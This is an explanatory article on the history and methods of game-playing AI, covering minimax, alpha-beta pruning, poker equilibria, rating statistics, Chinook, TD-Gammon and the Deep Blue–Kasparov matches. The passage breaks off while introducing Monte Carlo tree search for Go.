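# Game-playing AI from chess to Go to poker, and where machines overtake human experts

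## How game programs are built and how their contests are scored

Game-playing AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to play games such as chess, Go and poker, usually to match or beat strong human players. The field is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) argued that chess was a good starting point because its rules and goal are exact, it is neither trivial nor too hard, and most people agree that playing it well takes thought. He hoped that a chess program would lead to machines for harder jobs, such as translating languages and making simple military decisions. Since the 1990s, programs have beaten the best human players at checkers, chess, Go, poker and, most recently, Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the identity of its pieces.

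### Game trees and minimax

Ann and Bob take turns removing one or two matches from a pile of four. Ann goes first, and whoever takes the last match wins. The game tree contains the starting position and every position that can follow from it, with a branch for each possible move. This tree has only five complete lines of play, so Ann can solve the game by working backward from the ends. A win for Ann counts as +1 and a loss as −1. If she takes two matches, Bob can win by taking the other two, so her move is worth −1. If she takes one, three remain. If Bob then takes two, Ann takes the last one, and if he takes one, she takes the last two. She wins either way, so taking one match is worth +1 and is her best move. This method, in which a player chooses the move with the best result against the opponent's best replies, is called minimax.

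The same procedure would play perfect chess if a computer could finish it, but the tree of possible games is too large. If a player has about b legal moves in each position (the branching factor) and a game lasts d moves, counting both sides' moves, the tree holds roughly bᵈ lines of play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts b at about 35 and d at about 80 for chess, and at about 250 and 150 for Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid. That makes 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²³, lines for chess and 250¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰, for Go. Shannon used slightly lower figures and got 10¹²⁰ for chess. He estimated that a machine checking a million lines a second would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though the division actually gives about 10¹⁰⁶ years. Many lines lead to the same position, so there are far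 fewer positions than lines, but Shannon's estimate of 10⁴³ positions is still too many for a table listing the right move for each.

Programs therefore stop the search early and estimate the outcome with an evaluation function, a rule or network that scores a position without playing it out. Shannon's sample version gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way. The program looks a few moves ahead, scores the positions where it stops, and carries the scores back by minimax. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move.

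The method fails badly if the search stops at the wrong moment. Just after White's queen captures Black's, for example, a count of the pieces puts White nine points ahead, even though Black is about to recapture. Shannon therefore wanted the evaluation function applied only to quiet positions. Writing a good evaluation function also takes a lot of work. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used one with more than 8,000 features. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the team spent most of the preceding year designing, testing and tuning it.

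Self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, can avoid some of that labour. To build their Go program AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict the moves of human experts. They then had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game they adjusted it to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only to predict human moves.

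### Hidden information and equilibrium

Chess and Go are games of perfect information, because both players see the whole state of the game. In a game of imperfect information, at least one player knows something another does not. Poker is the standard example. The most important variant for AI is Texas hold'em, in which each player receives two private cards, up to five shared cards appear face up on the table, and the players bet before and after those cards arrive. "Heads-up" means only two people play, and "no-limit" means a player may bet any amount up to all the chips in front of them.

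Suppose you have just picked up your two cards in heads-up poker. Your opponent holds two of the other 50, which makes 1,225 possible hands. The 1,225 resulting positions form one information set, which is the set of all positions a player cannot tell apart given what that player has seen. You would like to fold against a pair of aces and raise against a seven and a two, but you have to choose one way of playing for the whole set. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) note in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that in Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, an information set can grow from hundreds of positions to millions and shrink again within a few moves.

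Games with hidden information, such as poker, are harder for computers because a position has no fixed value that a program could look up or estimate in isolation. The value of a large bet depends on which hands the opponent is likely to hold. That depends on how the opponent would have bet with each of them, which in turn depends on what the opponent has inferred about your cards from your betting. Size does not explain the difficulty, since heads-up no-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017).

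Hidden information also lets opponents exploit a predictable player. If a poker player bets heavily only with good cards, opponents learn to fold. Good players therefore mix their actions at random, and game theory offers a standard for the right proportions, the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option at random a third of the time. Every reply to that strategy breaks even on average, so neither player can gain by switching.

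Now let one player favour rock, choosing it half the time and the other two options a quarter each. An opponent who always answers with paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for a profit of a quarter of a stake per game. That figure is the strategy's exploitability: how much a perfect opponent could win against it. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. It protects its user but does not hunt for weak opponents. Against someone who plays rock every time, the one-third mixture still only breaks even, while a child would switch to paper. (Poker is kinder to equilibrium players, since many blunders there, such as folding a winning hand, cost money without anyone setting out to punish them.)

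### Elo ratings and luck

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, devised by the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. With a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. The formula can also be solved for d, the rating lead that a result implies. If a program scores 80%, then 1 + 10^(−d/400) must equal 1/0.8, or 1.25. So 10^(−d/400) is 0.25, and d is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 4, about 241 points. The rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, use a rounded table that converts the same score to 240.

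A rating is meaningful only within the pool of players it was calculated from, so a rating earned against other programs cannot be compared directly with a grandmaster's. If one player wins every game, the formula gives no finite rating difference, because it reaches 100% only at infinity. FIDE's table uses 800 points in this case by convention.

Before converting a score, one should check whether luck could have produced it. The binomial test does this by assuming that the two players are equally strong, so that each game is a coin toss, and calculating how often the score would be at least that lopsided in either direction. If a program beats a champion 7–3, the probability is 34% (352 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses), so luck could easily explain the result. A score of 21–9 is also 70%, but equal players would produce a score that uneven only about 4% of the time, and for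 70–30 the probability is below one in ten thousand. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when this probability is under 5%. The simple version of the test leaves out draws and assumes that neither player learns from one game to the next, which is doubtful when a human can study the program's play overnight.

Poker needs far longer matches because luck in the cards can hide a difference in skill. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Professionals consider 50 mbb/hand a sizable edge, according to Moravčík and colleagues. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) simulated a million hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em with a big blind of 2 chips. They found a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 26 chips per hand. That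 is 13 big blinds, or 13,000 mbb, about 260 times the 50 mbb edge.

Averaging over n hands divides this spread by the square root of n, and a margin is statistically significant once it reaches roughly twice the result. Detecting an edge of 100 mbb/hand therefore takes about 68,000 hands, and detecting an edge of 50 takes about 270,000. A chess player who scores 65% has an edge of 0.15 points per game, and each game's score differs from an even score by at most half a point, so by the same arithmetic 44 games are enough. Even at these lengths, a player with exactly the stated edge would pass the test only about half the time. The poker estimate is consistent with a 2015 match in which professionals beat the program Claudico by 91 mbb/hand over 80,000 hands, a result Burch and colleagues place "only on the edge of statistical significance".

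AIVAT, the method they proposed, removes much of the luck from the results after play. For each card dealt, it compares the estimated value of the resulting position with the average over all the cards that could have been dealt, and subtracts the difference from the player's winnings. It does the same for the random choices of any player whose strategy the researchers know, in practice the program. These corrections average out to zero, so poor value estimates make the method less effective but do not bias it towards either side. In the simulated hands, the spread fell from 26 chips to about 8, which cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. Better value estimates reduce that number further. In *PokerSkill* (2026), a study of language models playing poker, 5,000 corrected hands were as informative as about 150,000 raw ones.

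### Four achievements that news reports confuse

"Computer beats humans" can mean that a program beat one champion once, is reliably stronger than every human, is hard to exploit, or has solved the game. Each of these standards requires different evidence, and a program can meet one without meeting the next.

Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch 3½–2½, a margin of one game. Winning one match that narrowly shows that a machine can play at the champion's level, but it doesn't establish which of the two would win a longer series.

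Programs that reliably outplay humans are usually called "superhuman." The term should mean that a program has beaten the best available human players over enough games that luck is an unlikely explanation. To test their program Obscuro against this standard, Zhang and Sandholm matched it with the top-ranked human at Fog of War chess. Obscuro won 16–4, and equally skilled players would produce a margin at least that wide about 1.2% of the time. A superhuman program can still be far from perfect, because it has been compared only with the people who have played it, and they may all have missed the same weakness.

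A program is hard to exploit if no opponent can beat it by much, even one who has studied its full strategy and plays only to defeat it. A program can win matches and still be very easy to exploit. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested leading no-limit poker programs against this kind of opponent and found that every one of them would have lost less by folding every hand, which loses 750 mbb/hand, the average of the two forced bets. Moravčík and colleagues list losses of between 3,302 and 4,675 mbb/hand for three such programs, some of them among the best in the annual computer competition. Such tests can expose a weakness but can't rule one out, because nobody can compute the perfect opponent for a game as large as no-limit hold'em, and a program may survive only because the attack was too crude.

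Solving a game means establishing what happens when neither side makes a mistake. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer et al., 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the result of perfect play but no way to achieve it. For example, mathematicians know that the first player can win at the board game Hex, but on large boards nobody knows how. A weak solution adds a strategy that secures the result from the opening position, and a strong solution covers every position, including those that only bad play could reach. Ann's match game is easy to solve strongly, but chess remains unsolved despite the strength of its programs.

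Researchers use "solved" more loosely for games with hidden cards. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, call the two-player game with fixed bet sizes "essentially weakly solved", where "essentially" allows for a remaining error too small for a person to notice. Under this criterion, according to Business Insider's *Computer Scientists Have 'Essentially Solved' Two Player Limit Texas Hold'em Poker*, someone who played 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years would have at least a 95% chance of being unable to tell the computer's strategy from a perfect one.

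## 1950 to 1997: Checkers, backgammon and chess

### Shannon's two strategies

In his 1950 paper, Shannon also described a choice that occupied chess programmers for the next half-century. A program can examine every legal move to a fixed depth, which he called a type A strategy, or examine only the promising moves and follow them further, which he called type B.

Shannon expected type A to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side means evaluating about a billion positions, so even a machine that evaluated one position per microsecond would need more than 16 minutes per move, or ten hours for its half of a 40-move game. It would still see much less far ahead than a world champion, who can sometimes calculate 15 or 20 moves.

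Strong players look that far ahead by ignoring nearly all the possible moves. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move. In one case that Shannon cites, the master considered 16 lines of play and 44 positions. Shannon sketched two rules that would let a program do something similar. One keeps the search going until the position is quiet, up to a limit of perhaps ten moves. The other scores each move for how much attention it deserves, with checks and captures near the top, and the program ignores more of the low-scoring moves as it looks further ahead.

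Type B's second rule can discard a brilliant move because it looks bad at first, as a queen sacrifice usually does. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, programmers nonetheless favoured type B until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made type A programs stronger. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips for Deep Blue, dates the change to Chess 4.5, a program of the late 1970s. He writes that it gave the first sign that hardware speed might achieve more than imitating human thought (Hsu, 1999).

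### Samuel's checkers program

Shannon thought the chief weakness of his design was that the machine would not learn from its mistakes. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, worked on that problem in his spare time. He chose checkers (draughts) over chess because the simpler rules let him concentrate on learning, and he reported the results in 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*.

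Samuel's simpler method was to have the program remember positions. For example, after searching three plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), the program saved the starting position and the resulting score. If a later three-ply search ended at that position, the program used the saved score, which already reflected three further plies, so it looked six plies ahead while searching only three. Memory was scarce, so the program gradually discarded positions it rarely met. With about 53,000 positions stored, it played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel called it a better-than-average novice and "definitely not an expert".

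The more ambitious method adjusted the evaluation function. Samuel divided the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed the weights in its evaluation function after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program drastically changed Alpha's weights, in case small adjustments could no longer improve them.

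Alpha decided what to adjust by comparing its score for the previous position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the newer score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour. No human had to label moves as good or bad, but Samuel did have to supply the features. The program used 16 at a time from a list of 38, and he found no satisfactory way for it to generate its own.

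Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of play, such a program could play better checkers than the person who wrote it, which was a low standard. *Checkers Is Solved* recounts that the program won a single game against a capable player in 1963, and that people exaggerated the result over the years until some claimed computers had solved checkers. But in his 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel described the program as "still unable to outplay checker masters".

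### Chinook, Tinsley and the solution of checkers

Exaggerated claims about early checkers programs left the impression that the game had nothing more to offer, and most researchers turned to chess. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta returned to checkers in 1989 with a program called Chinook. The world champion, Marion Tinsley, had lost no more than five games since 1950. In 1990 Chinook finished second to him in the US championship without losing a game, which earned it the right to challenge for the world title. The American and English federations refused to let a computer play for the title. Tinsley, who was bored with his human opponents, resigned it and agreed to play Chinook. The federations then hastily created a separate man-machine championship.

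Chinook was mostly a type A program. It searched every line at least 19 plies deep, searched deeper in positions that needed it, and scored the resulting positions with about two dozen hand-weighted components. The team tried to set the weights automatically, as Samuel had, but the results were worse.

Chinook's great advantage was a set of endgame databases, tables that give the exact result of every position with few enough pieces. The team built them backward, starting with one-piece positions, which are wins for the side that has the piece. From any two-piece position, play either leads to a one-piece position, whose result is known, or repeats without end, which is a draw. The team then used the two-piece table to fill in the three-piece table, and so on. By 1992 the tables covered every position with up to seven pieces and some with eight, about 40 billion in all. Checkers players must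 capture when they can, so pieces disappear quickly, and Chinook's searches reached positions in the databases within a few moves of the start. It could usually work out the result of a game within the first ten moves. The result was usually a draw, so the team had Chinook choose the draws in which a human was most likely to go wrong.

Tinsley beat Chinook in London in August 1992 by four games to two, with 33 draws. If two equal players played six decisive games, one would win by at least two games about two-thirds of the time, so the score alone does not show which was better. Chinook lost three games because of mistakes in the opening and forfeited the other in a drawn position. For the rematch, the team gave the program twelve times as much opening knowledge, a faster computer and databases of 148 billion positions.

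The rematch began in Boston on 15 August 1994. The first six games were draws, though Tinsley came close to losing the second. He then felt unwell, and on 18 August he withdrew and gave up the title. Doctors diagnosed cancer the following week, and he died in April 1995. Chinook became the first program to win a world championship from a human, but it won by forfeit, so the match did not settle whether it would have beaten Tinsley over the board.

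Don Lafferty, whom the team considered the second-best human player, took Tinsley's place in Boston. He and Chinook each won one game and drew the other 18. They played again in January 1995, when Chinook won one game and the other 31 were draws. Lafferty had played for a bad ending that he thought he could draw, but Chinook had identified it as lost many moves earlier. One win in 32 games proves little, but in 1994 and 1995 Chinook lost only one of its 152 games against masters and grandmasters. By 1996, according to *Checkers Is Solved*, it was much stronger than any living human player.

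Schaeffer's team settled the matter another way, by solving the game. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, far too many to tabulate, so the team worked from both ends. They extended the databases to all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces, and searched forward from the start until the lines they needed reached the databases. The forward search could skip most positions because proving that a player can avoid losing requires only one good answer to each of the opponent's possible moves. One program tracked the unfinished proof and picked the positions most worth resolving, and others tried to resolve them. The forward search covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions, about one in five million of the total.

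In 2007 the team announced a proof that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Chinook can now play from the standard starting position without ever losing, so even Tinsley at his best could only have drawn. Tournament players usually choose the first three moves at random, and the proof needed only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings, so it does not settle all of tournament checkers. The work also depended heavily on hardware. The databases for eight pieces took seven years to compute, finishing in 1996, but by 2001 the team could do the same calculation in a month.

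### Backgammon

In July 1979, BKG 9.8 became the first program to beat a world champion at any board or card game. Written by Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University, it played backgammon, a race around a board in which dice decide how far the pieces can move. It beat the new champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in Monte Carlo for a prize of $5,000, as Berliner describes in *Backgammon AI*. Both sides made mistakes "but the dice favored the program", he told Bishop in *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ*. Berliner, an intermediate player, thought he was still slightly better than his program.

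Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, developed at IBM in the early 1990s, was a much more serious contender. Two dice can produce 21 distinct rolls, and a player typically has about 20 legal ways to play each one, so every ply multiplies the number of positions by around 400. Because this growth makes deep search impractical, TD-Gammon looked only one to three plies ahead and relied on its evaluation function, a neural network that estimated each side's chances from a description of the board.

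The network learned by temporal-difference learning, the method that Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes. It rests on the idea that an estimate made later in a game is usually better than one made earlier, because less of the game remains to be played. After each turn the program changed the network's weights, w, by

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) (∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …)

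Here Yₜ is the network's estimate at turn t, and ∇Yₜ is the change in the weights that would raise that estimate fastest. The number α sets the step size, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier turns. After the last move, the game's actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁.

Suppose the network gives a player a 60% chance of winning, then 45% after the next turn. The difference is −0.15, so the program changes the weights to lower its estimate for the earlier position. If λ is 0.5, it applies half as strong a correction for the position one turn further back, a quarter for the one before that, and so on. Samuel's Alpha had also corrected old scores, but it used only its own later scores, while TD-Gammon also used the result of the game. Over many games, information about the results spreads backward from the final positions to the opening.

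TD-Gammon started with random weights, so its first games were nonsense. It trained by playing both sides, choosing whichever move the network rated highest. The version that played experts in 1991 had trained on 300,000 such games, according to Backgammon Galore's *Backgammon Books*. Given only a plain description of the board, the network reached a strong intermediate level. After adding features designed by hand, Tesauro judged it "extremely close to the world's best human players" in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*.

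TD-Gammon's results support the claim that it came close to the best human players, but not that it was better. According to the encyclopedia entry *TD Gammon*, it lost by 13 points over 51 games in 1991, by 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and, in 1993, by one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Because backgammon involves dice, 40 games are too few to show which of two strong players is better. A later analysis of the 1993 games played out the alternative moves many times to estimate how many points each side lost through errors. It estimated that TD-Gammon lost 0.163 points per game through its choices of move and Robertie lost 0.188, so the program may have played slightly better despite losing.

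Tesauro thought the dice had helped his program learn. A chess program that plays itself can repeat the same few games and never discover other ways to play, but in backgammon the dice keep producing new positions. They also ensure that games end, since even players moving at random eventually get their pieces home. And they make it easier to learn to evaluate positions, because a small change in position usually changes the chance of winning only a little, whereas in chess moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss.

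### How Deep Blue worked

Chess programmers in the same years were relying on search, and the basis of their search was alpha-beta pruning, a way to get the answer that minimax gives without examining the whole tree. Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the evaluation function scores the nine resulting positions like this:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
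|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, 0, +2 | −7 |
| C | +3, −6, +5 | −6 |

The program starts with A and checks all three replies. Black would choose the first, so A is worth +1. Under B, the first reply scores −7. White can already get +1 from A, so B is worse whatever the other two replies score, and the program skips them. Under C, the first reply scores +3, which is better than +1, so the program checks the second. That one scores −6, so the program skips the third. It correctly chooses A after evaluating six positions instead of nine.

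The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had started with B, followed by C and then A, it would have had to evaluate all nine positions. With the best move and the best replies first, five would have been enough. In a large tree, the best order roughly halves the exponent, reducing the number of positions from bᵈ to about 2bᵈᐟ². With 35 legal moves in each position, plain minimax to a depth of 12 plies means evaluating 35¹², or 3.4 × 10¹⁸, positions. At 126 million positions a second, Deep Blue's average speed in 1997, that would take about 850 years. Perfectly ordered alpha-beta needs to evaluate about 3.7 billion positions, which would take about half a minute at the same speed.

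Deep Blue grew out of ChipTest and Deep Thought, which Hsu, Murray Campbell and others built at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. In 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, and part of the team then moved to IBM. Campbell and colleagues describe the 1997 version of Deep Blue as an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 custom chess chips, for a total of 480 chips. Each chip could generate moves, evaluate positions and run a short search at 2 to 2.5 million positions a second.

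In theory, that comes to about a billion positions a second. But splitting a search among hundreds of chips wastes much of their capacity, because some branches are far larger than others, which leaves some chips idle. Against Kasparov, the machine averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, and its highest sustained speed was 330 million. According to Hsu, in a typical 12-ply search one node searched the first four plies, all 30 nodes shared the next four, and the chips searched the last four.

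In three minutes Deep Blue could examine every line to a depth of about 12 plies, a full-width search of the kind Shannon called type A. But the team doubted that this would beat Kasparov. Deep Thought had once lost a correspondence game to the chess master Mike Valvo, who had clearly calculated further ahead than the machine. The team therefore added a selective, type B search, which reduced the depth of the full-width search by about two plies.

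Deep Blue used a system of credits to decide which lines of play to search further. If one move in a position was much better than all the others, the player was more or less forced to make it, and the program credited that side with a fraction of a ply. A single forced move earned too little to extend the search, but when a line contained several and their credits passed two plies, the program used them to search that line further. Each side had its own total, and when one side used credit the other lost the same amount, which kept the search from growing without limit. Along forcing lines Deep Blue searched as far as about 40 plies, or 20 moves by each player, which is the depth Shannon attributed to a world champion at his best.

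The chips also searched past the normal depth, following captures and some checks until the position was quiet, much as Shannon had proposed. Hsu cites an early measurement in which this technique, called quiescence search, was worth as much as four extra plies. It multiplies the number of positions searched by only two to four, whereas four more plies of ordinary search can multiply that number by a thousand.

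The evaluation function was built into the chips. Its features, some 1,600 more than in 1996, ranged from a particular piece on a particular square to elaborate judgements about the safety of the king. A rook is stronger on a column with no pawns in its way, so it earned a bonus there. Deep Blue also gave a rook about half that bonus if the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn, since the capture would move the pawn off the column. The team set most of the weights by hand, but they used a training method of Tesauro's to check the weights for the pawns that shelter a king, found that they were too low, and raised them.

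Grandmasters supplied much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge. Before the 1996 match, Joel Benjamin beat a small, single-node version of the program 2–0, which convinced the team that he would make an excellent consultant. He wrote most of the opening book, with help from Nick De Firmian, John Fedorowicz and Miguel Illescas. The book held only about 4,000 positions because the program could fall back on a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. It used the database to calculate a bonus, worth up to half a pawn, for each move that strong players had favoured. The program also had tables of every ending with five or fewer pieces, though these hardly mattered in the matches.

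People could also adjust the program during a match. Hsu writes that in 1997 the team changed the weights of some features between games. Kasparov was therefore playing against both the machine and the experts who adjusted it, much as assistants help a human champion prepare for the next game.

### Kasparov against Deep Blue, 1996 and 1997

The first match took place in Philadelphia in February 1996, over six games at normal tournament speed. The normal speed mattered because computers had been beating grandmasters at fast chess since 1977, and even the best humans make simple mistakes when rushed. The machine, an earlier version with 216 chips, searched 50 to 100 million positions a second.

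Deep Blue won the first game, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion under tournament conditions. Kasparov won the second, and the third and fourth were draws, leaving the score at 2–2. By then he had worked out the program's weaknesses, and he won the last two games easily to take the match 4–2. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report a general belief that he would have increased his lead if the match had continued.

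The rematch ran from 3 to 11 May 1997 in New York, for a prize fund of $1.1 million. Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six.

**Game 1.** Kasparov played quietly with White and built a small advantage. When Deep Blue suddenly opened the position, he gave up a rook for a lesser piece and a pawn, believing that computers misjudge such trades, and won the ending. The game later became famous for a reported software fault. The statistician Nate Silver, who interviewed Campbell for his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, wrote that near the end a bug left the program unable to choose a move, so it picked one at random. According to Silver, Kasparov could not make sense of the move and concluded that the machine must have calculated extraordinarily far ahead. The story might explain some of what followed, but it depends on memories about fifteen years old.

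In Game 2, Kasparov chose a passive defence with Black, hoping for the kind of closed position that computers handled badly. Deep Blue slowly restricted his pieces, and he resigned. Benjamin said the audience had seen "chess" and not "computer chess". People analysing the game on the internet soon found that Kasparov could have forced a draw by perpetual check from the final position. His team waited to tell him until he had drunk a glass of wine at lunch the next day. He later said he had never before resigned a drawn game.

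In game 3, Kasparov got a dominating position and sacrificed a pawn, but he could not make progress and the game was a draw. Afterwards he talked mostly about game 2, and suggested that human players might have been choosing moves for the machine.

Kasparov was most suspicious of Deep Blue's 37th move, which placed its bishop in the centre of the board when the obvious alternative was a queen move that won material. He said only the world's best players could have found the bishop move, and he couldn't understand how a machine that found it had missed an easy draw a few moves later. Campbell was furious at the suggestion.

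Computer chess experts had an ordinary explanation. Schaeffer and Plaat write that Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of the usual three. It had first preferred the queen move, but as it searched deeper the score for that move fell, because Black would get good play in return for the lost material. Deep Blue was designed to take extra time when the score of its favourite move dropped sharply, and it used that time to find something better. The drawing line at the end of the game was a few plies too deep for it. (Kasparov had missed it as well, so it can't have been very easy.)

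The technical record fits this account. Campbell and colleagues later ran a single-node version of Deep Blue on the position before the disputed move, and estimated that its search reached as far as 39 plies along some lines. They also write that the rule about rooks behind capturing pawns was critical in this game. Kasparov had asked IBM for printouts of the machine's calculations, but two weeks after the May 1997 match he still had not received the complete set. IBM eventually published the logs. Nobody has produced evidence of human interference, and programs that run on home computers now routinely find moves of this kind.

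In Game 4, Kasparov again had Black and played an opening he had never used in a tournament. He sacrificed a pawn for active pieces and reached an ending that looked winning. Short of time, he missed at least one win, and the game ended in a draw.

In Game 5, after two days' rest, Kasparov had White for the last time. He came out of a queen exchange with the better position, and his advantage grew with each move. Many grandmasters expected him to win. Deep Blue let his pawn advance, attacked his king with its remaining pieces and forced a draw by perpetual check, which left the match tied at 2½–2½.

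In Game 6, Kasparov chose the Caro-Kann, a solid defence that he seldom played. On the seventh move he made a well-known mistake, probably by playing two routine moves in the wrong order. Deep Blue sacrificed a knight, and Kasparov never developed his pieces. He resigned after 19 moves, in less than an hour, and lost the match 3½–2½.

Deep Blue had won two games to Kasparov's one, and one of its wins came from Kasparov's blunder in the opening. Over both matches Kasparov was still ahead, 6½–5½. Schaeffer and Plaat, who admired the machine, thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to take his chances. They also pointed out that Deep Blue had never had to qualify. Other leading grandmasters with different styles might have given it more trouble. Deep Blue's opening book held 4,000 positions, but those prepared especially for Kasparov never came up.

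Kasparov blamed himself for his preparation and IBM for the match conditions. IBM was his opponent, the sponsor and the employer of everyone who ran the event. Schaeffer and Plaat agreed that this was unsatisfactory, but noted that he had not objected in 1996, when he won. He challenged IBM to play ten more games that autumn, and asked for an independent organiser and the records of ten other Deep Blue games to study in advance. The request was reasonable, because he had gone into the match with almost no recent games by Deep Blue to study, while its team could study his whole career.

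IBM refused a rematch. It had already won, and it estimated that the free publicity was worth $500 million. According to IBM's own history of Deep Blue, the company retired the machine to the Smithsonian in Washington. As a result, Deep Blue played only twelve games at full strength against a human in serious competition, all against Garry Kasparov.

### When chess engines pulled ahead

Matches against other programs over the next ten years settled whether computers had overtaken the best human chess players. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in 2003. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's ten best players, 5½–½. In late 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, who was still world champion, 4–2 without losing a game. It ran on ordinary PC hardware, whereas Deep Blue had needed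 a supercomputer and hundreds of special chips.

Neither match was long enough to settle the question alone. Excluding draws, Deep Fritz won two games to none, and a score that lopsided would occur half the time between equal players. Hydra won five to none, which would occur about 6% of the time. But the results all favored the programs, which were improving every year while the humans were not. *Checkers Is Solved*, published by Schaeffer's team in 2007, named Deep Fritz as an example of a superhuman chess program. The years from 2005 to 2007 are a better date than 1997 for when computers clearly became stronger than people at chess.

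Few grandmasters have played serious matches against engines on equal terms since. In January 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players. It gave him a head start in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves, and still won 2½–1½. The best engines now have ratings above 3,600 on lists based on games between computers, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. If ratings from the two pools were comparable, a 700-point lead would give an engine an expected score of about 98%.

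## 1998 to 2018: Go, and programs that taught themselves

### Why Deep Blue's method failed at Go

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of the board. Stones never move, but a player who fills every empty point next to an enemy group captures it. When both players pass, each counts their own stones and the empty points those stones surround, and the higher total wins. The rules are simpler than those of chess, yet when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, a decent amateur could still beat the best Go programs. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur who also wrote Go software, beat the program Many Faces of Go after giving it a 29-stone head start.

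One obstacle was the number of legal moves, about 250 in a typical Go position compared with 35 in chess. Even a search with perfectly ordered alpha-beta pruning would need to evaluate some 490 trillion positions to look 12 plies ahead. At Deep Blue's average speed that would take 45 days, while the same search in chess would take half a minute. Those 12 plies would cover only a small part of a Go game, which lasts 150 moves.

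The lack of a good evaluation function was a worse obstacle. A chess program gets a rough score by counting pieces. In Go every stone is alike, and the result depends on which groups survive. That may take dozens of moves to settle. In a "ladder", for example, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and a single stone far from the fight can decide whether the group escapes. Shannon's advice to score only quiet positions helps little, because a Go board often has several unfinished fights at once. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, no scientist found rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to learn to judge a position.

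### Monte Carlo tree search

A program can easily score a finished game of Go. To judge an unfinished position, it can therefore play random moves for both sides until the game ends, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often each side wins. Programmers call these random games rollouts or playouts. They worked very well in backgammon but produced only weak amateur play in Go.

But random opponents often miss good replies. Suppose your move threatens a large group, and your opponent has ten possible replies, only one of which saves the group and wins the game. A random player finds that reply a tenth of the time, so your move appears to win 90% of games, even though it loses against a competent opponent.

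Monte Carlo tree search, which the French programmer Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, corrects this error. The program keeps a tree of the positions it has examined and adds to it by running simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the tree, choosing whichever move looks best for the player whose turn it is. When it reaches the edge of the tree, the program adds a new position and plays random moves from there to the end of the game. It then updates the average result of every move along the path.

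If the program always chose the move with the best average, it might abandon a good move after one unlucky playout. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed a remedy the same year. Their program chooses the move with the highest value of

average result + c √(ln N / n)

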